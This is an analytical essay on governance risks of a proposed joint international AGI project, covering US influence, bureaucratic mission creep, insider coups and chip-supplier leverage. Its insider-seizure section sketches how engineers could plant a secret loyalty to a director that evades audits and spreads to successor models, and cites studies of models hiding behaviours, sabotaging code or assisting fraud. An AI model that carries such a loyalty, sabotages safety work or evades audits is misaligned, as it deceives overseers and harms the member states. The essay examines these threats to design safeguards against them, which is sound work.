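Some of the influence looks like an exchange of favours. The UN Security Council has ten temporary members, whose votes the major powers sometimes want. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland studied up to 314 IMF arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008 and found that countries on the Council got about 30% fewer conditions on their loans. They conclude that the IMF's main shareholders give easier terms in return for political influence. An earlier paper, *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* (2006), covered 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary members were more likely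 to be in an IMF programme, but their loans were no larger.

Temporary membership is useful evidence because joining the Council suddenly changes a country's value to the US but not its economy. Loan conditions can also be used to threaten members. Malis and colleagues cite Zimbabwe, which reversed its position in the Council in 1992 after a threat of new IMF loan conditions over its opposition to a US-sponsored resolution on Iraq.

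The World Bank may give easier terms to countries close to the US without any bargain. In *Pleasing the Principal*, Clark and Dolan (2020) analysed the reforms the Bank required as conditions for paying out loans to government budgets between 2005 and 2018. They measured each country's distance from the US by its record on important votes in the UN General Assembly. Moving from the closest position to the farthest was associated with 30% more conditions, spread over about 60% more policy areas. Having a seat on the Security Council made no difference, which is hard to explain if countries were trading votes for easier terms. The officials Clark and Dolan interviewed could not recall anyone asking for weaker conditions, and the main finding surprised them.

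Clark and Dolan think the staff did it themselves. Donors refill the Bank's fund for the poorest countries every three years, so employees have a reason to keep the largest donor happy. Some might also share the donor's outlook without noticing. The Bank's headquarters are in Washington, its president is traditionally American, and US citizens made up a quarter of its staff in 2006–2015, compared with 6% for Indians, the next largest nationality. The interviews are weak evidence of unconscious bias, since people who were surprised by the pattern might have been biased without knowing it or might not have been biased.

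If this explanation is correct, engineers on a joint AGI project could consistently favour the US without being told to. They would make thousands of small choices about which abilities to train first, which safety worries to report upwards and whose requests to answer quickly. Under MacAskill's plan, most of them might work for American companies that depend on the US government for contracts and permits. No voting rule would prevent this favouritism, because none of these choices would reach the board.

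Contractors can also have their own interests. Malik and Stone describe how multinational companies seek influence at the World Bank, including through the governments that control it and through its staff evaluations, since staff members' careers depend partly on how their projects score. A company that builds a joint project's models would have at least as many ways to influence the project.

Treating the largest funder as a single actor is also a simplification, since the White House and Congress often want different things. Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, re-examined four earlier studies and found that the evidence of American influence came from years of divided government. Presidents seem to use their influence over the Bank more when they have less control over the U.S. aid budget. A president could similarly use an AGI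 project to get capabilities that Congress had refused to pay for.

### How strong is the evidence?

The main challenge to the evidence of American dominance in IMF lending comes from Copelovitch and Powers (2021). *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* argues that this evidence depends heavily on using UN votes to measure closeness to the US. Between 1981 and 2017, a borrower's distance from the US on that measure had almost no correlation with the size of its loan (−0.07) or the weight of its conditions (−0.03). Two other measures, based on the treaties countries have signed and the international organizations they have joined, gave mixed results. In some tests, countries further from the US were more likely to get a loan. Average closeness to the IMF's five largest shareholders often predicted outcomes just as well as closeness to the US alone.

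This somewhat weakens the idea that the US runs the IMF by itself. It is less of a problem for Stone's study, in which American aid predicted better treatment and UN votes did not. Clark and Dolan found the reverse at the World Bank, where UN votes mattered and aid did not. They suggest that aid is a poor measure because so much of it goes to a few countries, such as Israel and Egypt. That may be true, but it is a little worrying that each study depends on a measure that failed in the other. Clark and Dolan's result for the number of conditions also loses statistical significance when they drop countries with missing data, which removes over 40% of their sample.

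On balance, the US probably gets better terms for its friends, especially in emergencies, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and much of the influence may belong to a group of rich countries with similar interests. Influence over a joint project founded by the US and eight of its allies could be shared in the same way. Outsiders would then have more to fear from the founders acting together than from the US acting against the other eight.

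### Leaving, or threatening to

Much of the largest funder's informal power comes from the threat that it will leave, and the US has recently made that threat more believable. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the World Health Organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The organization's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion originally proposed. The US also withdrew from the UN Human Rights Council and gave notice that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026, Trump ordered the US to withdraw from 66 more international bodies.

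UNESCO should cope better with losing US funding this time than it did in 2011. That year the US stopped paying its dues after the members admitted Palestine, and UNESCO lost about 22% of its regular budget. By 2025 the US provided about 8% of its funding.

MacAskill's project would depend on the US for 52% of its funding. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, of which the US would pay $520 billion. If the US pulled out, the other investors would have to more than double their payments to replace its share. They would also lose access to the half of the project's data centres on American soil, which the US might seize.

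Only the US could effectively threaten to leave. A small member that left would still be banned from building its own AGI, but the US could take its companies, its engineers and much of the chip supply, and carry on alone. The project's exclusive mandate can hardly bind the US, which does the most to enforce it. The allies' best response would be to withhold chipmaking equipment, which might slow an American project but would not revive the joint one.

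Smaller members sometimes win concessions. Carnegie and Clark (2020) examined reforms at the World Bank from 1944 to 2018 and found that the Bank usually made concessions to allies of its major stakeholders. When it was performing badly and other members were more likely to protest or leave, it made concessions to them instead. Members who had no alternative to a joint AGI project could not count on such concessions.

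Malis and colleagues use a mathematical model to explain why a dominant state might withdraw from an organization. In the model, the organization's staff recommend projects, and the dominant state and the other members decide whether to fund them. Staff with limited expertise need the dominant state's support, so they recommend some projects that serve its political interests. More expert staff can win over the other members on the merits. The dominant state's votes are then worth less to it, and at some point it prefers to leave. The model deliberately simplifies by assuming that staff want only to get projects approved and, in the main version, that the dominant state cares only about politics. Still, it implies that the US might be more likely to abandon an AGI project that is very competent and independent.

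### Caps, supermajorities and money in advance

Capping the US vote at 40%, as Intelsat did, would end US control of ordinary decisions, but the US could still block anything that needed two-thirds. Removing that veto would require a cap below one-third, which the US would have to accept while paying for half the project. MacAskill proposes giving the US 52% because he doubts it would join for less. A cap that begins several years later, as Intelsat's did, is easier to agree on, but if AGI arrives before then, the cap would come too late for the most important decisions.

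Supermajorities help smaller members only if the threshold is hard for the US to reach and enough decisions require one. Raising the threshold makes it harder for the US to impose decisions but easier for it to block them. At 85%, even a member with 16% of the votes has a veto. Requiring the approval of six of the nine founders is a better protection because it gives the smaller founders power without giving the US any more. It would also let any four founders block a major decision, even if they held only 7.5% of the votes combined. Such a veto may be acceptable for releasing a model's weights but dangerous for an urgent safety measure. The treaty could let a few members pause a deployment but require many to start one.

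Members could also pay the whole cost of a training run before it began, so that the US could not threaten to cut off the money halfway through. Immunity from national courts would help to protect the project's account from American creditors and judges. But each new run would need new money, and the project would still need chips, electricity and export licences. IMF members also pay in their shares ahead of time, yet Stone found that the US got its way there in a crisis. Paying early would probably do more to keep the project running than to make it independent.

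## Bureaucratic autonomy and mission creep

If the smaller members stopped the United States from running a joint project, the project's staff might end up running it instead, even if nobody planned this. Governments set up international organizations to do work they can't easily do themselves, and the officials who do the work soon know far more about it than the governments do. Over time, these officials may take on tasks nobody gave them, or keep the organization going after it has stopped being useful.

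### How members lose control

Political scientists often analyse this problem with principal-agent theory, in which a principal gives a job to an agent that has its own interests and that the principal can't fully monitor. In an international organization, the member states are the principal and the staff are the agent. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines agency slack as independent action by the agent that the principal does not want. The agent may shirk, which means making as little effort as possible, or engage in slippage, which means moving policy towards its own preferences. Engineers on an AGI project would be shirking if they skimped on tedious safety tests. Pursuing research that the members would have refused to approve would be slippage.

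Autonomy is the scope staff still have to act independently once the members' controls are in place, and they may use it well or badly. It differs from discretion, which members grant on purpose. Hawkins and colleagues cite the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who could largely choose which sites to visit but had little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

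Disagreement among the members gives the staff more discretion. Suppose nine members have one vote each, and the staff decide how long to test a model before starting a larger training run. The members' ideal lengths are one month, two months, and so on up to nine, and each member prefers lengths closer to its ideal. If five votes can overrule the staff, only a five-month test will survive a vote. If overruling them takes six votes, the staff can choose any length from four months to six. If it takes all nine, they can choose any length from one month to nine, and staff who are in a hurry will choose one month.

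Supermajority rules protect small members from the largest funder, but they can also weaken the members' control over staff. The effect depends largely on what happens when the board is deadlocked. Deploying a model is a major decision in MacAskill's draft treaty, so a divided board would prevent it. But where staff may go ahead unless the board overrules them, a divided board could not stop them.

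Hawkins and colleagues also count authority as delegated only if the principal can take it back. A project with a decisive strategic advantage over its members would no longer be their agent in this sense.

### Authority from expertise

Principal-agent theory does not explain what the staff want. Many NATO officials opposed that organization's expansion in the 1990s, contrary to the common assumption that bureaucrats want bigger budgets and more territory. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) raises this objection, among others, and starts instead from the sociologist Max Weber's view that people obey officials because officials follow impersonal rules and have specialized knowledge. Much of officials' power comes from appearing merely to serve others.

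Much of that power comes from defining problems, and officials can gain it without disobeying anyone. For example, the UN refugee agency's working definition of a refugee affects what happens to thousands of people, and its staff have made life-and-death decisions about refugees without consulting them.

The same rules and expertise can lead an organization to defeat its own stated purpose, which Barnett and Finnemore call a pathology. Procedures may become ends in themselves. The UN came to treat elections as the sign of a successful mission, and in Bosnia elections ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent. Staff with the same professional training may stop noticing information that doesn't fit their worldview. Exceptions may also become routine, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan found when she studied the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Barnett and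 Finnemore see a similar pattern at the refugee agency, which once required that refugees' returns be safe and voluntary. It gradually made exceptions, and forced returns became more common.

They knew of no systematic study of this last process in international organizations, and they chose their examples to illustrate a theory rather than to test it. Their account still matters for designing safeguards. If slack comes from selfish staff, closer monitoring and threats to cut the budget should reduce it. Those methods will work less well on staff who believe they are doing what the members asked.

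Researchers have tried to measure how independent secretariats are. *Means of Bureaucratic Influence* (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well, 2024) uses a distinction between autonomy of will and autonomy of action, developed by the public administration scholars Michael Bauer and Jörn Ege. Autonomy of will is a secretariat's capacity to form its own preferences. It is greater when staff have similar backgrounds and permanent contracts, leaders come from inside the organization, and the secretariat has its own research units. Autonomy of action is the ability to act on those preferences. It depends on the secretariat's powers over the agenda and over disobedient members, its staff numbers, and its independent income. Each of these eight indicators counts for up to one point.

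An AGI project could score highly on many of them. If it hired a single American company to build its models, as MacAskill's plan allows, most of the engineers might already share a nationality and a working culture. If it funded itself by selling access to those models, it would get the highest score for income.

### The World Bank and the IMF

Mission creep is the gradual spread of an organization's work beyond its original purpose without a clear decision by its members. In adaptation, the members knowingly choose the new work. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, even in the best-known case.

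The World Bank began in the 1940s as a lender for reconstruction and development. By 2001 it was active in so many fields that it overlapped with UNESCO and the World Health Organization. In *The World Bank's Mission Creep* (Foreign Affairs, 2001), Jessica Einhorn, a former managing director of the Bank, wrote that its mission had become so complex that "it strains credulity to portray the bank as a manageable organization" (quoted by Global Policy Forum). According to *Overstretched and Underloved* (Wilks, 2001), government ministers, UN officials and street protesters all thought the Bank had influence in too many areas.

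The staff were only partly responsible. *From Reluctant Champion to Development Ringmaster*, a law journal article, blames rich countries and campaign groups for pushing the Bank to take up many humanitarian causes. Each new task had supporters, but probably no one would have chosen all of them together, and the Bank became overloaded more than domineering.

World Bank staff did have considerable influence over what counted as a development problem. Barnett and Finnemore cite the anthropologist James Ferguson, who compared the Bank's description of Lesotho with what historians and geographers knew about the country. The description bore little resemblance to the country, but the problems it identified were exactly those the Bank knew how to solve.

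The International Monetary Fund is a clearer example of expansion that started with officials. In the 2000s few countries needed its loans, and its managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, spoke of the need to keep it relevant. Senior officials expanded its work into trade and oil, and later into climate and health. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) reports interviews with two former members of the Fund's leadership, who explained that in quiet times the leaders "need to look for other things to do". The Fund could expand without changing its mandate because it may deal with anything "macro-critical", a term that means important to the whole economy and can cover almost anything. American officials objected in 2023, even though the president at the time supported international work on climate, and they objected again in 2025 under a president who did not.

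Liu tested how common this is with 630,500 job advertisements from 234 international organizations, published between 2007 and 2024. The advertisements show what work managers plan to do, which formal mandates often don't. Liu found that when climate change and AI became more prominent, only organizations whose most powerful member made the issue a priority expanded into the new field. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, organizations dominated by the United States reduced their work on climate.

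If Liu is right, officials usually start the expansion, but in directions the leading member already favours, and they sometimes go further than it wants. Mission creep and capture by the largest funder would tend to occur together. The staff of a joint AGI project might, for example, offer Washington help with military planning before anyone there had asked for it.

### Growth and survival

Between 1950 and 2001, the staff of 24 international organizations grew by an average of 3.2% a year, while their membership grew by 2.5%. In *Staff growth in international organizations*, Vaubel, Dreher and Soylu (2007) estimated that a 10% increase in membership was associated with an increase of about 13.6% in staff, after allowing for differences in the organizations' tasks. They suspect weak supervision, because as membership grows, each country pays a smaller share of the costs and has less reason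 to check how the organization spends the money.

Growth may also have more innocent causes, such as the greater need for coordination in larger organizations. Ten officials form 45 pairs who might have to consult each other, and twenty form 190. Vaubel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also report that most of their results depend on leaving general time trends out of the analysis, so the evidence that poor supervision causes growth is fairly weak.

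Average staff growth fell from 4.6% a year before 1985 to 1.2% afterwards, and seven organizations shrank. Vaubel and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to the United States, which cut its contributions to some organizations and left others. But growth in government employment in 18 rich countries slowed almost as much, from 3.2% to 0.6%, so American pressure may not explain all of the slowdown.

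Organizations can also survive without achieving much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organizations that were meant to promote free trade among their members. An organization counted as dead if the standard yearbook did not list it or described it as inactive. It counted as a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less with one another than their size, distance and other basic features would predict. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. This measure can count an organization as a zombie even if it has found a new purpose. The West African bloc ECOWAS, for example, never did much for trade but became an effective peacekeeper.

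Over a longer period, outright death is common. Of 561 international organizations created since 1815, 218 no longer exist, according to figures cited by Debre and Dijkstra (2020) in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*. In their own study of 150 organizations, the size of the secretariat was the only significant predictor of which ones died, and those with large staffs seldom did. Officials may have fought to save their employers, but governments may also give more staff to the organizations they most want to keep. Debre and Dijkstra do not try to settle which explanation is right.

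Treaty provisions that add flexibility, a category that includes expiry dates, had no detectable effect on whether organizations survived. This is discouraging for MacAskill's plan to make the project temporary, although legal limits might still restrict what a surviving organization does.

### Inside an AGI project

The staff would have an unusually large knowledge advantage over governments. Governments can check for themselves whether refugees have gone home or a dam has been built, but they cannot see a flaw in a model's weights. They would have to rely on the engineers, who would work for a contractor under MacAskill's plan. During an intelligence explosion, even the engineers might need AI systems to explain the latest research.

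The engineers would also have much influence over what counted as "safe". MAGIC doesn't specify who judges safety, so whoever designed the tests and set the pass marks would largely decide when work on a stronger system could begin. Standards could slip without anyone intending it. If each review accepted 10% more risk than the one before, after ten reviews the project would accept about 2.6 times the original level.

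The word "safety" could come to cover almost any new task, as "macro-critical" does at the IMF. To defend against AI cyberattacks, the staff might want to build AI that can carry them out. They might also want to monitor the world's data centres to check that no one is secretly training a rival model. Each request could be reasonable, and the members might approve each one, but together they would give the project powers that few governments would have agreed to at the start.

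Most of the staff would probably benefit from continued development. Liu thinks international officials care about their careers and about taking part in important work, and a larger training run would serve both. A long halt would be especially hard on MAGIC's scientists, who could not take similar jobs elsewhere. But the staff would not necessarily push for speed. A project that hired mainly safety researchers might be more cautious than its members, particularly if those members were afraid of China. Without competitors, the project might also just become slow.

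AI could then remove disagreement among colleagues, which is a check on nearly every bureaucracy. At the UN refugee agency, lawyers responsible for protecting refugees have often resisted regional offices that wanted to send people home sooner. At the World Bank, a leaked memo about staff discontent helped start the public debate of 2001. If AI systems ran the safety tests and wrote the reports to the board, managers would have to persuade fewer people, and fewer people could leak information. Copies of one model would also tend to miss the same things. Payroll would no longer be a reliable measure of the organization's growth, since the organization could do ten times the work with fewer employees.

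Bureaucratic autonomy and mission creep can develop without a conspiracy. A deliberate takeover by the project's leaders is a separate danger, but it would be easier if member governments had already stopped understanding the project's work. Governments could use AI to check the staff's reports if they also had access to the models and test records. They would have to act quickly, because an intelligence explosion might leave only months, whereas the United States let many international organizations grow for decades before reining them in.

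### The case for independent staff

Weak staff are also a risk, because someone else may control them. Clark and Dolan found that World Bank staff seem to have favoured countries close to the United States without being asked. Officials with permanent contracts and a secure budget would have less reason to do so. Gray found that trade organizations were more likely to be active if they could attract good staff and let them carry out policy independently. This is only a correlation, but a joint project would certainly need excellent engineers, and few of them would want to work where politicians overruled every technical judgment.

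Many secretariats are also much less powerful than the term "runaway bureaucracy" suggests. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that international organizations are not inherently harder to control than domestic government agencies. In *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter*, Ege, Bauer and colleagues (2022) found that low autonomy of will helps to explain why some secretariats have no influence on global policy, while autonomy of action made little difference. If the same holds for an AGI project, limiting the staff's formal powers may constrain them less than its designers hope, because their influence would come mainly from having firm views of their own.

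Formal independence is not a reliable guide to behaviour either. Jörgens and colleagues describe the secretariat of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has little formal autonomy but actively promotes new policies. The European Commission has much more autonomy, yet it often refrains from promoting policies because it expects member states to object. This restraint depends on member states being able to act on their objections. Governments might not be able to do so with a project whose staff held the most capable AI in the world.

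The treaty could give safety testers permanent jobs and the right to stop a training run, but always require the members' approval to start one. The testers could still misuse that right, such as by refusing to let work continue until they got a larger budget, but the members would have time to argue with them.

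## Seizure of control by insiders

One person or a small group of insiders could also deliberately take over a joint project, using its AI to gain power that the members never gave them and hiding the plan until it is too late to resist. This differs from bureaucratic drift, in which officials mostly believe they are doing what the members want. Safeguards against drift may not work against a plotter, who will know the rules and look for ways around them.

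The director, who has authority over everyone else, could try to seize control. So could a small technical team, whose members might be the only people who know exactly what went into a model's training. Under MacAskill's plan, that team would work for a contractor, whose executives might also want power. Officials on loan from a member state might secretly work for their own government. Some of these people would need each other's help, since the director may not know how to alter a model, and engineers who do may lack the position to rule.

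### Why coups need many people

In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp took Berlin with the help of mutinous soldiers and declared himself chancellor of Germany. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers went on general strike, and he gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

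A plot is harder to carry out when it needs more people, because any of them might expose it. If each person approached had an independent 1% chance of exposing the plan, a plot that needed five people would stay secret about 95% of the time, while one that needed 500 would stay secret less than 1% of the time. These numbers are only illustrative, because real people influence one another.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit, even in established democracies, by doing the work of people who might refuse. It describes three ways this could happen: leaders could replace people with AI that obeys only them, developers could build secret loyalties into AI, and insiders could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

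AI research already depends less on people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model. But Anthropic's automated monitors flag only one or two of every thousand records of AI activity, or roughly 100,000 a week, and people read about 50 of those. That is at most about one in a million of all records.

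### AI workers loyal to a leader

A leader who replaces officials with AI can openly choose systems that obey only the leader. A president could defend this loyalty as military discipline, and the director of a joint project could ask for assistants that follow the director's instructions.

Seizing control would at first be harder for insiders in a joint project than for insiders in a national government. The director would have no army or police, and the member states would keep theirs. A Dutch engineer would also have little reason to help an American director take power over the Netherlands. But a staff of mixed nationalities is a safeguard only while the project needs human staff. If ten thousand copies of one AI model replaced them, the copies would have no nationality and might all follow the same manager's instructions.

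The AI systems used by members' armies and ministries could also become a weakness. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single developer can compromise all of them. An exclusive mandate would leave only one provider of the most advanced systems.

It is also unclear who would stop a rebellious director. MacAskill and Hadshar, in their Forethought note on world government, worry that the chief executive of a private AI company could outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it once AGI arrived. They think the government of the company's country would probably notice and could take control by force. The host state of a joint project could do the same, but it would then control the project, at least for a while, so the other members might hesitate to ask for its help.

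### Secret loyalties

An AI model could be secretly loyal to a government, a company or one executive, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. A narrow loyalty would affect the model's behaviour only in rare circumstances, while a broad one might influence everything it did, with the model using its own judgment about how to help. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but it is not known whether anyone can build broad ones with current methods.

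In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said the behavior was unintended. Users could notice it because Grok was open to the public and displayed its searches. A deliberate loyalty in a model that only a few governments could use would be much harder to spot.

A joint project would make secret loyalties easier to plant. A plotter would need to alter only one family of models to reach every user. No rival laboratories would have the skill and motive to expose the change, as Hadshar and Davidson pointed out about a single Western project. MAGIC's secrecy rules would also have scientists work in separate compartments, so each might see only a harmless-looking part of the plan.

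The members would not fully trust each other, which could make it harder for insiders to seize control. MacAskill expects each country to demand checks and balances, possibly including its own auditors, for fear of being disempowered by the others. Engineers from several countries are also less likely to share a loyalty than employees of one company. But mistrust could also tempt a government to make the AI secretly loyal to it before its partners did the same, and a project with nine founding countries would give nine intelligence services a chance to place people inside.

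A joint project might be harder to corrupt than a private company if the members' own experts could inspect the training data and the weights, but it would probably be easier to corrupt if they received only the contractor's reports.

### Exclusive access

Insiders might not need to alter a model if they alone could use it. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems that are better than any person at weapons design, cyberattacks, persuasion or political strategy. Developers normally use new models before releasing them. During an intelligence explosion, a few months of private use could be very valuable.

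An exclusive mandate helps seizure by insiders more than it helps the other mechanisms, because no competitor would push the project to release its best model, and potential victims would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

Member governments would demand the same access as the director to keep insiders from seizing control. Dividing the model weights among the governments could prevent theft of a model, but it would not stop researchers from misusing a model the members had already agreed to run. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent parties access to the strongest systems. A joint project could give the members' governments and parliaments access on the same day as its own managers, perhaps with limits on the most dangerous uses. However, wider access would create more opportunities for theft and misuse.

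### From a hidden change to a seizure of power

A joint project's director who expects to lose a vote on a second term could persuade two of the contractor's engineers to train the next model to favour the director in situations that rarely come up in tests. A third engineer who reviewed the change might recognize it, but the two could avoid that review if the project's rules let them approve each other's work.

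Two months later, auditors test the finished model for many kinds of dangerous behaviour. They do not think to check whether it favours the director, so they find nothing. The project then uses the model to write code, select training data for its successor and summarize the safety tests. The successor acquires the same loyalty and the summaries leave out anything suspicious, without the engineers doing anything further that could be detected.

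After six months, the members' delegates are using the successor to prepare for board meetings. It gives each of them plausible reasons to extend the director's term and to let the director approve training runs without a vote. The delegates might well agree. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time.

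Someone could still discover the plot. Two delegates with opposing interests might compare notes and find they had received the same advice, or an engineer might find the original change in an old log. The members could then stop using the model and investigate with an older one. If they discovered the plot only after the model's successors also ran their cyber defences and part of their armed forces, they might be unable to stop it.

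The change is easiest to catch before the altered model starts checking other models. After that, investigators would need records that neither the model nor the director could edit.

### What audits can find

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) suggests that auditors would miss many hidden loyalties. In the study, auditors who could test a model only from outside never detected a planted loyalty to a politician unless they knew which politician it served. Checks of the training data worked better.

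*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing methods on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings generally helped less. Models trained more thoroughly not to confess were harder to catch.

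This test was easier than a real audit in that the investigator started from the premise that there was something to find, but harder in that the investigator was a fairly small model. A stronger model might do better, though plotters could also use stronger AI.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone has tampered with a model, and an audit finds 58% of tampering and never raises a false alarm. A clean result still leaves about a 2% chance of tampering. Repeating the audit may not help much if it tends to miss that kind of tampering.

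Tests for other kinds of misbehaviour are not very reassuring either. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release failed to warn it of serious misalignment in its own AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers tests of whether models will misbehave to be at an early stage and much harder than tests of what they can do (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) put models to work in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The researchers also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that can might behave well only when tested.

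Auditors checking a joint project's models for secret loyalties would have a short list of likely beneficiaries, including the director, the contractor's executives and the members' heads of government. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a loyalty must favour someone in particular, which gives defenders something specific to look for. Auditors could compare how a model handles the same request when it benefits the director and when it benefits a stranger. This would work less well if nobody suspected the beneficiary.

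### Stopping a plot early

Audits are unreliable, so hidden changes should be difficult to make. No single person should be able to change the values a project trains into its models. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends strict controls on both executives' and ordinary staff's access to the training process. IAPS's *AI Integrity* defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications, which rightly covers a secret change the director has approved. A joint project could require two reviewers from different countries and different employers to approve each change, which would be harder to arrange inside one company.

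The project should also publish the rules for its models' behaviour, so that outsiders can recognize a violation. The draft treaty that MacAskill published with Forethought suggests that these rules forbid loyalty to any one country or person. Anthropic already publishes such rules in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. But Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who must approve changes to it. A joint project could specify this in its treaty.

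A useful rule would require models to refuse to help anyone seize power unlawfully. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to refuse orders to break the law, much as people should. Claude's constitution has a similar rule against helping to concentrate power illegitimately. It compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and says the rule applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). If reliable, such refusals would restore some of the protection that soldiers and civil servants provided in 1920 and 1991.

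AI models do not yet reliably refuse to help insiders seize control. In simulations that Anthropic (2026) ran on leading models from six developers, some models sabotaged code or assisted with fraud. Insiders who control training could also remove the refusals, so this safeguard works better against people who only use the models. The law is sometimes unclear too, since the treaty, the host state's laws and another member's laws might conflict, and many leaders have taken power through steps that were each technically legal. If models refused whenever the legality of a request was in doubt, they might obstruct a board that was lawfully trying to remove its director.

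Logs of who used the models, and for what, would help investigators if someone outside the management kept a copy. People could not read them all, so AI would have to review most of them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that someone who can tamper with a model may be able to tamper with its monitor too, and suggests getting monitoring systems from an independent source. That would be difficult under an exclusive mandate, though members could keep older models or train smaller ones for monitoring. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the human reviewers as well, by giving them some flawed AI proposals and counting how many they reject.

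Staff who notice something wrong need a safe way to report it. Under MAGIC's employment terms, a scientist who exposed the director might lose their job and their profession. The treaty could let staff report to any member government, even about classified work, and guarantee their pay while the members investigated. As AI took over more of the work, fewer people would be there to report wrongdoing, so it might be worth keeping people in some jobs that AI could do more cheaply.

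The members also need to know in advance how they would respond. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a specialized internal audit, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and detailed response plans for an internal power grab. These plans should settle who may shut down the models, which AI systems the investigators can trust, and who runs the project if the director is a suspect.

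## Leverage of chip and cloud suppliers

A joint project with honest staff and a fair voting system would still have to buy nearly everything it ran on. One or a few companies control each of the hardest steps in making AI chips, and private American companies own most of the large AI data centres. These suppliers, and the governments that regulate them, could demand favours in return for supplying the project.

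### What the project would have to buy

An AI chip starts as a design, most often from Nvidia, which owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, prints the design onto silicon. For the most advanced chips, it uses extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. ASML needs mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and light sources from its own American subsidiary. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. Thousands of finished chips then go into a data centre that may use as much electricity as a city.

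The shares in this table are rough figures for 2025.

| Input | Main suppliers | Share of the market | Governments with legal power over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | Netherlands, Germany, US |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel far behind | TSMC about 90% | Taiwan, US |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | Nvidia well over half | US |
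| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly 100% together | South Korea, US |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Over 60% together | US |
| Electricity | Many local companies | No dominant supplier | Host state |

The US has so much legal power partly because its export rules can cover foreign goods made with American technology, including nearly all advanced chips. The US also hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, compared with 15% in China, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Companies owned 80% of AI computing capacity in 2025, up from 40% in 2019, according to *AI Supercomputers* by the research group Epoch AI.

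To start quickly, a joint project would have to rent computing power from cloud companies, buy them out or requisition their data centres. Some of these companies would have just lost the right to train their own frontier models, so they might not be very cooperative.

### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when a supplier raises its demands once the buyer depends on it. Suppose two companies each offer the project equivalent chips for $50 billion. The project picks one and spends $20 billion on buildings, cooling and software that work only with that company's chips. The company can now charge almost $70 billion, because switching would cost the project another $20 billion on top of the rival's price.

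A long contract can fix the price, but it can't be very precise about a chip that nobody has designed yet. The supplier might also want something other than money, such as early access to the project's models or a say in which company trains them. Meeting those demands would bring the supplier closer to capturing the project than paying a high price would.

The project could also threaten to stop buying from its suppliers. Nvidia gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from data centres, so it would be in serious trouble if the only lawful buyer of frontier chips bought nothing. TSMC and ASML are less exposed, because people would still buy phones and laptops.

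How a chipmaker and the project split the gain from a deal depends largely on what each could do without one. Suppose a year's supply of chips costs $100 billion to make and is worth $300 billion to the project, so a deal creates a $200 billion gain. In John Nash's standard bargaining model, each side gets what it could have earned elsewhere plus half the remaining gain. If neither has an alternative, they split the gain equally and the price is $200 billion. If the chipmaker could earn a $150 billion profit from other customers, only $50 billion is left to split, and the price rises to $275 billion. If instead the project could gain $150 billion by using another supplier, the price falls to $125 billion.

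In this example, a mandate that removed all the chipmaker's other customers would save the project $75 billion. It is unclear whether MacAskill's plan would remove them. He suggests that the US might get a guarantee that the most advanced chips go only to the project, but his draft treaty lets all members buy frontier chips. Companies would still need these chips to run existing models, and if they could keep buying them, the chipmakers would keep much of their bargaining power.

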